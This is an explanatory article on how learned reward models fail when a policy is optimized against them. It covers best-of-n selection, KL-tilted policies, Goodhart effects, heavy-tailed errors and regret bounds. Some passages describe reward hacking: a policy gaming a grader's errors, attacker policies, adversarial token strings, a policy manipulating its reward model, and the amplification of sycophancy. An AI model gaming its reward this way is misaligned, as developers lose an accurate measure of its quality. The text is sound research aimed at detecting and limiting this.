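# Random failures versus optimizer-found failures in testing learned reward models

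## What is a reward model tested on, and how do the two kinds of failure differ?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour in place of a human judge. It takes a task and a trajectory, which is one complete piece of behaviour such as an answer, a chain of reasoning steps or a robot's execution of a task, and outputs a number. Developers then train another model, the policy, to produce trajectories with higher numbers. They use a learned function because nobody can write a formula for helpfulness or good taste, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

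A reward model's score is only an estimate of the true reward, the quality that developers want to raise but can seldom observe directly. So before they train a policy, they test the reward model on trajectories whose quality they already know. Most of these trajectories come from sources other than the policy, and nobody chose them by their reward model scores. The policy's later output is different because training selects for high scores. Developers need to know whether good test results are evidence about that later output, because they have to decide how far to trust the reward model before the trained policy exists.

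In *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) studied automatic systems that grade short free-text school answers on their content. One exam question in their data asks how pandas in China resemble koalas in Australia and how both differ from pythons. A good answer might be that pandas live almost entirely on bamboo and koalas on eucalyptus, while pythons eat many kinds of prey. A grader has to accept many wordings, including misspellings, because the marks are for content. Suppose a company trains such a grader as a reward model, and then trains a language model to write answers that the grader scores highly.

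### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. They said which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the data. The paper turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating ratings from pairwise results. The gap between two clips' scores estimates how likely a person is to prefer one to the other, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

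For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the model is

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training adjusts $r$ to make the average of the following loss small over all the collected comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

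Suppose a teacher prefers the answer about diets to one that reads "Pandas and koalas are both bears." If the grader scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the predicted probability of the teacher's choice is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the grader reverses the two scores, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap also rises from 0.18 to 0.82, so training corrects the scores about four and a half times as strongly when the pair is misordered.

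The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers being compared. Adding the same amount to every score for a question therefore doesn't change the loss, and a score of 2.0 is meaningless without the scores of other answers to that question. The loss also covers only answers that somebody collected and compared. For any other answer, the score is an extrapolation, and Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that a limited set of human-annotated examples cannot cover the full diversity of answers a model might write.

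The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists other designs, including outcome reward models, process reward models, language models acting as judges, and signals such as a model's certainty or the consensus among its answers. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, whereas a process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning and so needs a rule for combining the scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) use the last step's score for models that estimate the chance of success, and the lowest step's score for models that detect the first error. Designs vary even more in robotics. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and found success probabilities, completion percentages, preference scores and expected returns all called rewards.

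### How a policy uses the score

The simplest use involves no further training. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers to the same question and the company keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the candidates matters. The more candidates there are, the further the surviving answers drift from what the model would ordinarily write, and KL divergence measures that drift. It compares the new distribution of answers with that of the initial policy, the policy as it stood before any optimization against the grader. For best-of-n, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give it as

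$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Picking from 4 answers gives 0.64 nats, from 100 answers 3.6, and from 12,500 answers 8.4. Beyond small n, each further nat costs nearly three times as many answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The language model writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable, in many small updates. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the score:

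$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the initial policy, and $\beta$ is a weight that the developer sets. If an answer scores 3.0 and the policy now writes it twenty times as often as it did at the start, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.30 and the reward is 2.7. With $\beta = 0.5$ the reward is only 1.5. The logarithm averaged over the policy's answers is the KL divergence from the initial policy, so the policy maximizes its expected score minus $\beta$ times that divergence. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the hope that the true reward rises with the score while the penalty helps preserve abilities from earlier training. But the penalty doesn't depend on an answer's quality, so it heavily penalizes an excellent answer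 that the initial policy almost never wrote and barely penalizes a wrong one that it already wrote often.

Liang and colleagues observe that selecting among candidates requires only that the reward model order them correctly, whereas training a policy on its score exposes that score to an optimizer. In their account, a reward model needs more fidelity as the optimization pressure on it grows.

### A bad answer and a scoring error

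"Failure" can mean a bad answer from the language model or an error by the reward model that scores it. If the language model writes that pandas are reptiles, the answer is bad, but the reward model makes an error only if it gives that answer a high score. Testers collect bad answers to look for these errors, which are called false positives. Reward models also underrate good answers, which wastes good work, but training moves a policy towards high-scoring answers and so tends to move it away from the underrated ones.

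A "high" score needs a definition because the scores have no natural zero. Bukharin and colleagues count an error when the reward model scores an answer with lower true reward above one with higher true reward. In simulated settings, two similar answers can meet that condition by chance. To avoid counting swaps between middling answers there, they also require the bad answer to score above the average for the initial policy's answers to the same prompt and to have a true reward more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average.

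Both conditions refer to the true reward, for which every experiment has to use a substitute. This can be human labels, answers that a program can check, the state of a simulator, or a "gold" reward model, usually a much larger one, whose scores define quality for the experiment. Human labels are imperfect too, with Coste and colleagues putting typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%.

### What separates random from optimizer-found failures

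A random failure is a bad trajectory obtained without using the scores of the reward model under test. An optimizer-found failure is a bad trajectory found by selecting or training for higher scores from that model. The distinction depends only on whether the model's scores influenced how the trajectory was obtained, not on how strange the answer looks or what score it eventually receives.

"Random" therefore has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. Ding and colleagues imagine a student who doesn't know what pandas eat and writes "banana bamboo carrots grass", hoping to include the right word. The student does this deliberately, but the answer is still a random failure if the student never saw a score. A string of random letters becomes an optimizer-found failure if somebody generates a million such strings and keeps the one with the highest score. Tiwari and colleagues designed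 tests of both kinds. Their edited solutions can be made without access to the reward model. Their adversarial token strings require its gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score, and their trained policies require the scores themselves.

Some cases are mixed. If a policy is trained against one grader, its wrong answers are, strictly defined, random failures for a second grader. But two graders trained on the same comparisons may well share errors, so these answers can be harder for the second grader than the label "random" suggests. A tester who writes trick questions after years of watching graders go wrong has also used scores indirectly.

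### The range of test material

The table is ordered from least to most pressure on the grader. The two examples in quotation marks are from Ding and colleagues; the others are illustrations.

| Test material | A bad answer to the panda question | Role of the grader's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | "fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc bw fhgkter" | None |
| Answers to other prompts | A correct answer from a chemistry paper | None |
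| Perturbed copies | A correct answer with its words in scrambled order | None |
| Outputs of other models | "So the panda has to eat bamboo to be able to consume bamboo" | None |
| Samples from the initial policy | A fluent answer about two kinds of bear | None |
| Best-of-n winners | The highest-scoring of 100 drafts, when it is wrong | They pick among existing answers |
| Outputs of a trained policy | A wrong answer in a style that many updates have reinforced | They change what the policy writes |
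| Outputs of an attacker policy | A wrong answer that this grader scores high and a second grader scores low | They steer a search for errors |

Random inputs vary in how closely they resemble real answers. Ding and colleagues drew letters and spaces uniformly, up to the length of an average answer, and drew words uniformly from the vocabulary of a general English corpus. They also sampled short sequences according to their frequency in real student answers, which produces nonsense on the right topic. Answers to other prompts are fluent and may be correct for those prompts, so they test whether the score depends on the question. Tiwari and colleagues test the same thing by replacing the question and keeping the solution.

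A perturbation is a deliberate edit to an existing trajectory. If the edit preserves quality, as a paraphrase does, the score should stay about the same. If it spoils the answer, for example by adding a false assumption to the reasoning, the score should fall sharply. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes edits such as padding and capitalizing harmful keywords, after which the preferred response should still be preferred. Only spoiling edits can supply bad answers, because an edit that preserves quality, such as replacing words with synonyms, turns a correct answer into another correct answer.

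The early rows are appealing partly because they take almost no effort to label. Noise can be marked wrong without anyone reading it. The sentence about consuming bamboo comes from GPT-2, an early language model, which Ding and colleagues did not train on the exam material so that it wouldn't answer correctly by accident. Once a competent policy writes the answers, somebody has to judge each one. Bukharin and colleagues note that human evaluation of a trained policy is costly and easily misses small misalignments.

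The last two rows differ in aim. A policy in ordinary training raises its score in any way it can, including by writing better answers, so only some of its outputs are failures. An attacker policy is trained specifically to expose errors. In the design of Bukharin and colleagues, its reward is the target reward model's score minus a multiple, typically greater than one, of a second reward model's score, provided that the target's score stays above the initial policy's average. They compare this attacker with answers from other prompts, synonym substitution, changes of style, and a policy that they deliberately trained too long. Adversarial token strings belong in the same category as attacker policies, but they need not resemble natural text, so they indicate a worst case more than anything a policy is likely to write. A policy in ordinary training may never reach the failures an attacker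 finds, so more optimization pressure does not make a test more realistic.

### Ranking accuracy

Benchmarks mostly condense the outcome of a test into ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the better output higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(r(x,y_+) > r(x,y_-)\big)\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, $y_+$ is the better output, $y_-$ is the worse one, and $D$ is the set of test pairs. A grader that orders 93 of 100 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 0.93, while random guessing would give about 0.5. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for language-model rewards, measures this accuracy on chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), also measures accuracy, but on new prompts from people.

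A reward model's accuracy depends on the output pairs it is tested on. It could correctly order every pair of a correct answer and its scrambled copy, and still do little better than chance on two fluent answers from a trained policy. Razin and colleagues therefore define accuracy relative to a distribution $D$ of output pairs. They point out that during RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy writes in response to the training prompts, so accuracy on a benchmark with very different prompts or outputs may be misleading. Accuracy also gives every misordered pair the same weight, whether the gap in scores is 0.01 or 5. A few bad answers scored far too high barely change the average, although selection by score is likely to pick exactly those answers.

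## Why can a reward model pass a random test and fail under optimization?

Suppose the panda grader scores every answer correctly except one. It gives its highest score to a fluent but wrong paragraph about two kinds of bear, which the language model writes once in every 1,000 attempts. Before relying on the grader, the company draws 500 answers from the model and asks teachers to mark them. The probability that that paragraph is not among the 500 is $0.999^{500} = 0.61$, and in that case the grader gets a perfect result.

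The company then turns on best-of-1000. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 candidates is the paragraph about bears is $1 - 0.999^{1000} = 0.63$, and the grader picks that paragraph whenever it appears. The most likely final answer is now an error that the random test would probably miss. The grader hasn't changed, but the random test contains each answer about as often as the model writes it, while best-of-1000 returns the top-scoring candidate no matter how rarely the model writes it.

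The usual formula puts the KL divergence between best-of-1000 and the original model at $\log 1000 - 999/1000 = 5.91$ nats. Many papers, including the one by Coste and colleagues, treat this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model seldom writes the same answer twice in n draws. For the panda grader, if all the other answers are distinct and individually rare, the exact value is 5.88 nats, compared with 5.91 from the formula.

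### How large would a random test have to be?

Best-of-n can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produced it. If the initial policy writes an answer with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns it}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. The same holds for any set of answers fixed in advance, such as all wrong answers that score above 0.9. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the multiplier for an answer as $nU^{n-1}$ (ignoring ties), where $U$ is the share of the initial policy's answers that score no higher than that answer. At n = 1000, the multiplier is about 368 for an answer at the 99.9th percentile and practically zero for a median answer.

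The n-fold limit makes a clean random test informative. If testers find no failures in $N$ independent draws, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, which is close to $3/N$. Combining the two bounds gives

$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns a failure}) \le \frac{3n}{N}.$$

A test of 500 answers with no failures bounds the initial failure rate at 0.6%, which is low enough to keep the bound for best-of-8 below 5%. For best-of-1000, the same calculation gives a bound of 6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee at most 5% at n = 1000, the initial rate must be below 0.00005, and showing that takes about 60,000 answers without a failure.

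This requires less human reading than it seems, because a failure here is a bad answer that scores above a fixed threshold, so people only need to read the answers above it. But the answers have to be sampled from the initial policy itself, on the kind of prompts where the company will use the reward model. If the company later changes the language model, it has to restart the count.

Perturbed trajectories don't give even this bound. If testers scramble the words of 60,000 correct answers and the grader rejects all of them, the result bounds the false positive rate only for scrambled answers. To extend the bound to the initial policy, testers would need to know how many times more often the policy produces any given answer than scrambling does. If one test answer in ten came from the policy, this factor would be at most ten, and 600,000 test answers without a false positive would give the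 same bound as 60,000 from the policy alone. But scrambling never produces a fluent paragraph about bears, so the factor for that answer is infinite and no number of scrambled answers is enough. Scrambled answers are still useful for testing whether the grader is sensitive to word order.

### What a KL penalty does to the initial policy

Reinforcement learning has no n to limit how far it can multiply an answer's probability. The KL penalty takes over that role, and it is possible to work out exactly which policy it favours. For a fixed prompt, training maximizes

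$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}.$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each initial probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{init}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$ into the objective turns it into

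$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. This is known as an exponential tilt of the initial policy. (Some papers, including that of Shapira and colleagues, write $\beta$ for the inverse of the coefficient used here.)

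Suppose the false positive that occurs once in 1,000 outputs scores 3 and every other output scores 0. With $\beta = 1$, its probability rises from 0.1% to 2%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 29%, and with $\beta = 0.3$ to 96%. The last policy is 6.4 nats from the initial one, not much further than best-of-1000.

The tilt also gives a rule for whole classes of answers. The new probability of a class $c$ is its old probability times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ within the class, divided by the average over all answers. When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and so

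$$\pi_\beta(c) \approx \pi_{\text{init}}(c)\left[1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}\right],$$

with both averages taken over the initial policy's answers. Under gentle optimization, a class of answers becomes more common exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, use the rule to predict which failures of a robot policy will multiply in training.

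A reward model can score every right answer above every wrong one, and optimizing against it can still make some wrong answers more common, because optimization compares each answer with the average one. Suppose the language model writes right answers 20% of the time, fluent wrong ones 20% and off-topic text 60%, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.38. With $\beta = 0.5$, right answers rise to 44% and fluent wrong ones to 29%, while off-topic text becomes less common. Fluent wrong answers become less common only under stronger optimization, falling to 12% at $\beta = 0.1$.

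Shapira and colleagues apply the rule to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. Agreement grows if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. The size of the change also depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the initial rate of agreement, so agreement changes slowly at first in a model that almost never agrees with a false claim.

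They also point out that the mean can mislead once optimization is stronger, because $e^{r/\beta}$ puts more and more weight on the highest scores. Suppose half of the initial answers are right and score 0. Of the wrong ones, 99% score −1 and 1% score 5. The grader then orders 99% of right–wrong pairs correctly, and the wrong answers have the lower mean. The tilt formula gives these shares:

| $\beta$ | Share of wrong answers |
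|---|---|
| No optimization | 50% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% |

Anyone watching the first part of this run would conclude that the grader was working. The answers that eventually took over made up only one in 200 of the initial policy's outputs, so a random test of 100 outputs would have had a 61% chance of containing none of them.

The tilt describes the end of an idealized optimization, in which the policy can take any shape and training runs until nothing improves. Real training takes many small steps. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models those steps with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its covariance with fitness. In one test, the experimenters trained a small policy with finitely many actions on a reward for the actions' hidden quality. They kept the reward fixed and varied how common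 a separate trait was at the start and how it correlated with that quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched these changes over training. So the covariance rule seems to hold during training as well as at the optimum. The tilt is less reliable for large changes to a neural network, because it only reweights individual answers, while fine-tuning a full policy also creates new behaviour, as Luo and colleagues note.

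### Goodhart effects and the tails of the error

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) with distinguishing four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. Let the score be the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average error is zero on random answers, but answers that score 4 have an average true reward of 2 and an average error of 2, because the two vary equally. The winner of best-of-1000 scores about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is true reward and 2.3 is error. The company gets only half the reward that the scores indicate, but its answers still improve, and more candidates would improve them further. *Embedded Agency*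 considers this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the policy outside the range where score and quality were related. Among student answers of 10 to 60 words, longer ones may well be better, and a grader trained on them may learn to reward length. It will then give a very high score to a repetitive 2,000-word answer. A larger random test doesn't help much, because students and the initial policy almost never write answers that long.

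The other two mechanisms, causal and adversarial Goodhart, are harder to separate from these in experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal Goodhart where informative answers happen to be longer, so selecting for length produces longer answers without making them more informative. According to the paper, this would probably look like regressional Goodhart in practice. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. The paper describes its own models as too weak for that and cautions that its scaling laws might break down for stronger ones.

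Errors in a measure can make optimizing it less useful or actively harmful, depending on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so the highest-scoring candidates tend to be worse than those scoring slightly lower.

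*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty prevents a reward model from failing under optimization. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. The paper proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy.

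Their construction leaves almost everything alone. Pick a large threshold $t$, and change the policy so that scores above $t$ occur with probability $c/t$ for some constant $c$. The average score rises by at least about $c$. If such scores had initial probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q}.$$

Suppose a policy's scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy that behaves the same way 99.9% of the time, and otherwise scores above 10,000, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the original. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability $e^{-t}$, either change would raise the average by about 10 with a divergence of about 10 nats.

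If the extreme scores come from errors, the true reward barely changes, because the policy still gives its old answers nearly every time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Random testing has almost no chance of detecting it. In the first version, the initial policy produces the extreme scores with probability $10^{-12}$, while the altered policy produces them once in a thousand answers.

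Kwa and colleagues prove that these policies exist, but do not claim that training would find them. They think score and KL divergence would more likely grow together. They also prove that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

That result requires the reward model's error to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example without independence, in which the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other answers get no error. The average error is zero at every level of quality, so a test that measured it would not reveal a problem. Yet as the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers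 approaches 0, the average before selection, because a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a huge error than from an excellent answer scored correctly.

Kwa and colleagues examined two actual reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The score distributions mostly looked normal, although Starling's was ambiguous on random tokens. Since sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

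So heavy tails were probably not the problem for these models, though no search can cover every sequence. But other experiments had found that true quality fell under optimization, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors depend on quality, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse.

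### When does a low test error limit the damage?

The tests so far have involved counting failures. Many developers instead measure the average size of the reward model's error and want to infer from it that the trained policy will have low regret, meaning that it loses little true reward compared with a good alternative policy. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) for the point that low prediction error need not imply low regret.

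If the trained policy writes no answer more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the test, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most $K$ times its average error on the test. Such a $K$ always exists if there are finitely many possible answers and all of them can occur in the test, so a small enough test error rules out high regret. But that error can be too small to achieve. There are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so if the test draws uniformly from them and training settles on one, $K$ is about $10^{470}$.

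Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work with a more forgiving quantity. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the reward model's error on an answer, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error on answers from the initial policy. They define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],$$

which is 1 for the initial policy and grows as a policy concentrates on answers that the initial policy seldom wrote. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

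$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|\Delta(y)| \le \sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For best-of-n, the coefficient is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. This is one case of the divergence bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). Developers who double the number of candidates therefore have to halve the mean squared error to keep the same bound.

The panda grader comes close to this limit. Suppose it gives the false positive a score of 1 when the true reward is 0, and scores every other answer exactly right. Its mean squared error on random answers is 0.001, which would look excellent in a test report. Under best-of-1000, the bound on the average error is 0.71, and the actual average error is 0.63.

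Bounding regret requires coverage of both the trained policy's answers and those of the good alternative. If the reward model's error is large on the policy's answers, their high score may be false. The model may also underrate the alternative's answers, in which case training will never move towards them. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n trades one requirement against the other. More candidates are more likely to include a really good answer, so the regret from missing one shrinks roughly as $C/n$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the good alternative. The regret from scoring errors grows as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. An intermediate n is best, but Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know in practice, especially for each prompt separately.

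They also prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. For any method that works from samples and scores, there is a case with test error $\varepsilon^2$ in which the regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is a limit on the good alternative's coverage coefficient. This is a worst-case result, as is their proof that best-of-n can have regret of order $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. Both results show that a reward model with a given test error might fail this badly, because a harmless one could have the same test error. They don't show how often real reward models do. The errors in such proofs are on exactly the answers that optimization selects, while a real reward model may have most of its errors on answers that score low anyway, and some errors are harmless.

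The guarantee a penalty provides depends on its form. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. Suppose a policy makes some answer a million times more likely, so it now occurs once in 1,000 outputs. That adds 0.014 nats to the KL divergence and 1,000 to the coverage coefficient. A KL penalty therefore barely increases under a change that makes the error bound useless, which is also how the policies of Kwa and colleagues avoid a large penalty.

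Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the $\chi^2$ divergence, which under their definition equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that is optimal under this penalty. With the right penalty weight, its regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the best possible in the worst case, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as $n$ grows.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the same divergence to sequential tasks, comparing how often two policies visit each state and take each action there. It assumes that the learned reward has correlation $r$ with the true reward under the initial policy, which is something a random test can estimate. A penalized objective then gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In its experiments, penalizing visit frequencies did better than penalizing differences between action probabilities in all the environments.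 In the version restated by *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty weight is

$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward. A correlation of 0.9 calls for about three times the penalty that 0.99 does. The guarantee is only as good as the estimate of $r$, however. If the company estimates it for the panda grader from 500 answers that happen not to include the false positive, it gets $r = 1$ and sets the penalty to zero.

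In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that squared error is the wrong measure. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which candidate scores highest, and human comparisons don't provide the true numerical rewards needed to calculate it. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two answers drawn from the initial policy is better. Without ties, this is one minus the ranking accuracy on such pairs. They measure success by the win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected answer wins against an ordinary one.

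On these terms, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to constant factors. This supports random testing, since the ranking accuracy that guarantees it is measured on ordinary answers from the initial policy. But Sriraman and Block agree that a large n still leads to reward hacking, and they propose a variant of best-of-n that penalizes unlikely answers to prevent it. With the panda grader, for example, at most 0.2% of random pairs contain the false positive, so ranking accuracy is at least 99.8%, but best-of-1000 still fails most of the time.

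### Can one compare reward functions without choosing a test distribution?

Another approach is to measure the distance between the learned reward function and the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for tasks in which an agent moves between states and gets a reward for each transition. EPIC is meant to predict the effect of optimizing a reward function without training a policy.

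Two reward functions can look different and still favour the same behaviour. An example is potential shaping, which pays the agent a bonus for entering a promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves. EPIC first removes any shaping. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a set of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and reports

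$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance implies low regret, but their bound on regret contains a factor $K$. $K$ is the largest ratio, over all transitions, of how often an optimal policy for either reward makes the transition to how often the coverage distribution contains it. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that the optimized policy makes, there is no bound. A uniform distribution over a finite environment always gives a finite $K$, but $K$ can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

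To see how much this matters, they built a reward function called Mirage for a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the opposite side of the wall from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of both, and then trained policies on it. The table lists these distances, multiplied by 1,000, alongside the distances for two rewards learned by ordinary methods.

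| Reward function | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On random or expert behaviour, Mirage scores best of the three imperfect rewards, and on expert behaviour it is as close to the true reward as the measurement can show. Yet policies trained on it do far worse than policies trained on the other two. The random policy rarely gets around the wall and the expert heads straight for the goal, so these tests mostly miss the spot where Mirage is wrong. A mixture of the two policies reaches that spot because it often gets around the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to defeat the method, and they conclude that any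 black-box test of a reward model can predict only what happens on the transitions it includes.

They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but this can make the measured distance between learned rewards misleading. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the step that removes shaping evaluates the reward model on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. A large distance may then reflect errors on transitions that no policy could make.

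*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines distances between reward functions without a chosen test distribution. It uses the environment's transition probabilities to remove every difference between two reward functions that can't affect how they rank policies, then rescales what remains and measures how far apart the two functions are. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

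STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on regret. Suppose training moves from one policy to another that the learned reward prefers. The loss of true reward, as a fraction of the range that policies can earn in that environment, is at most a constant times the distance. For at least one such pair of policies, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. EPIC guarantees neither bound when loss is measured this way. Its own regret bound scales with the size of the reward's values, which can be huge even if all policies earn nearly the same return.

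In 49,152 pairs of reward functions from small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Using a different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

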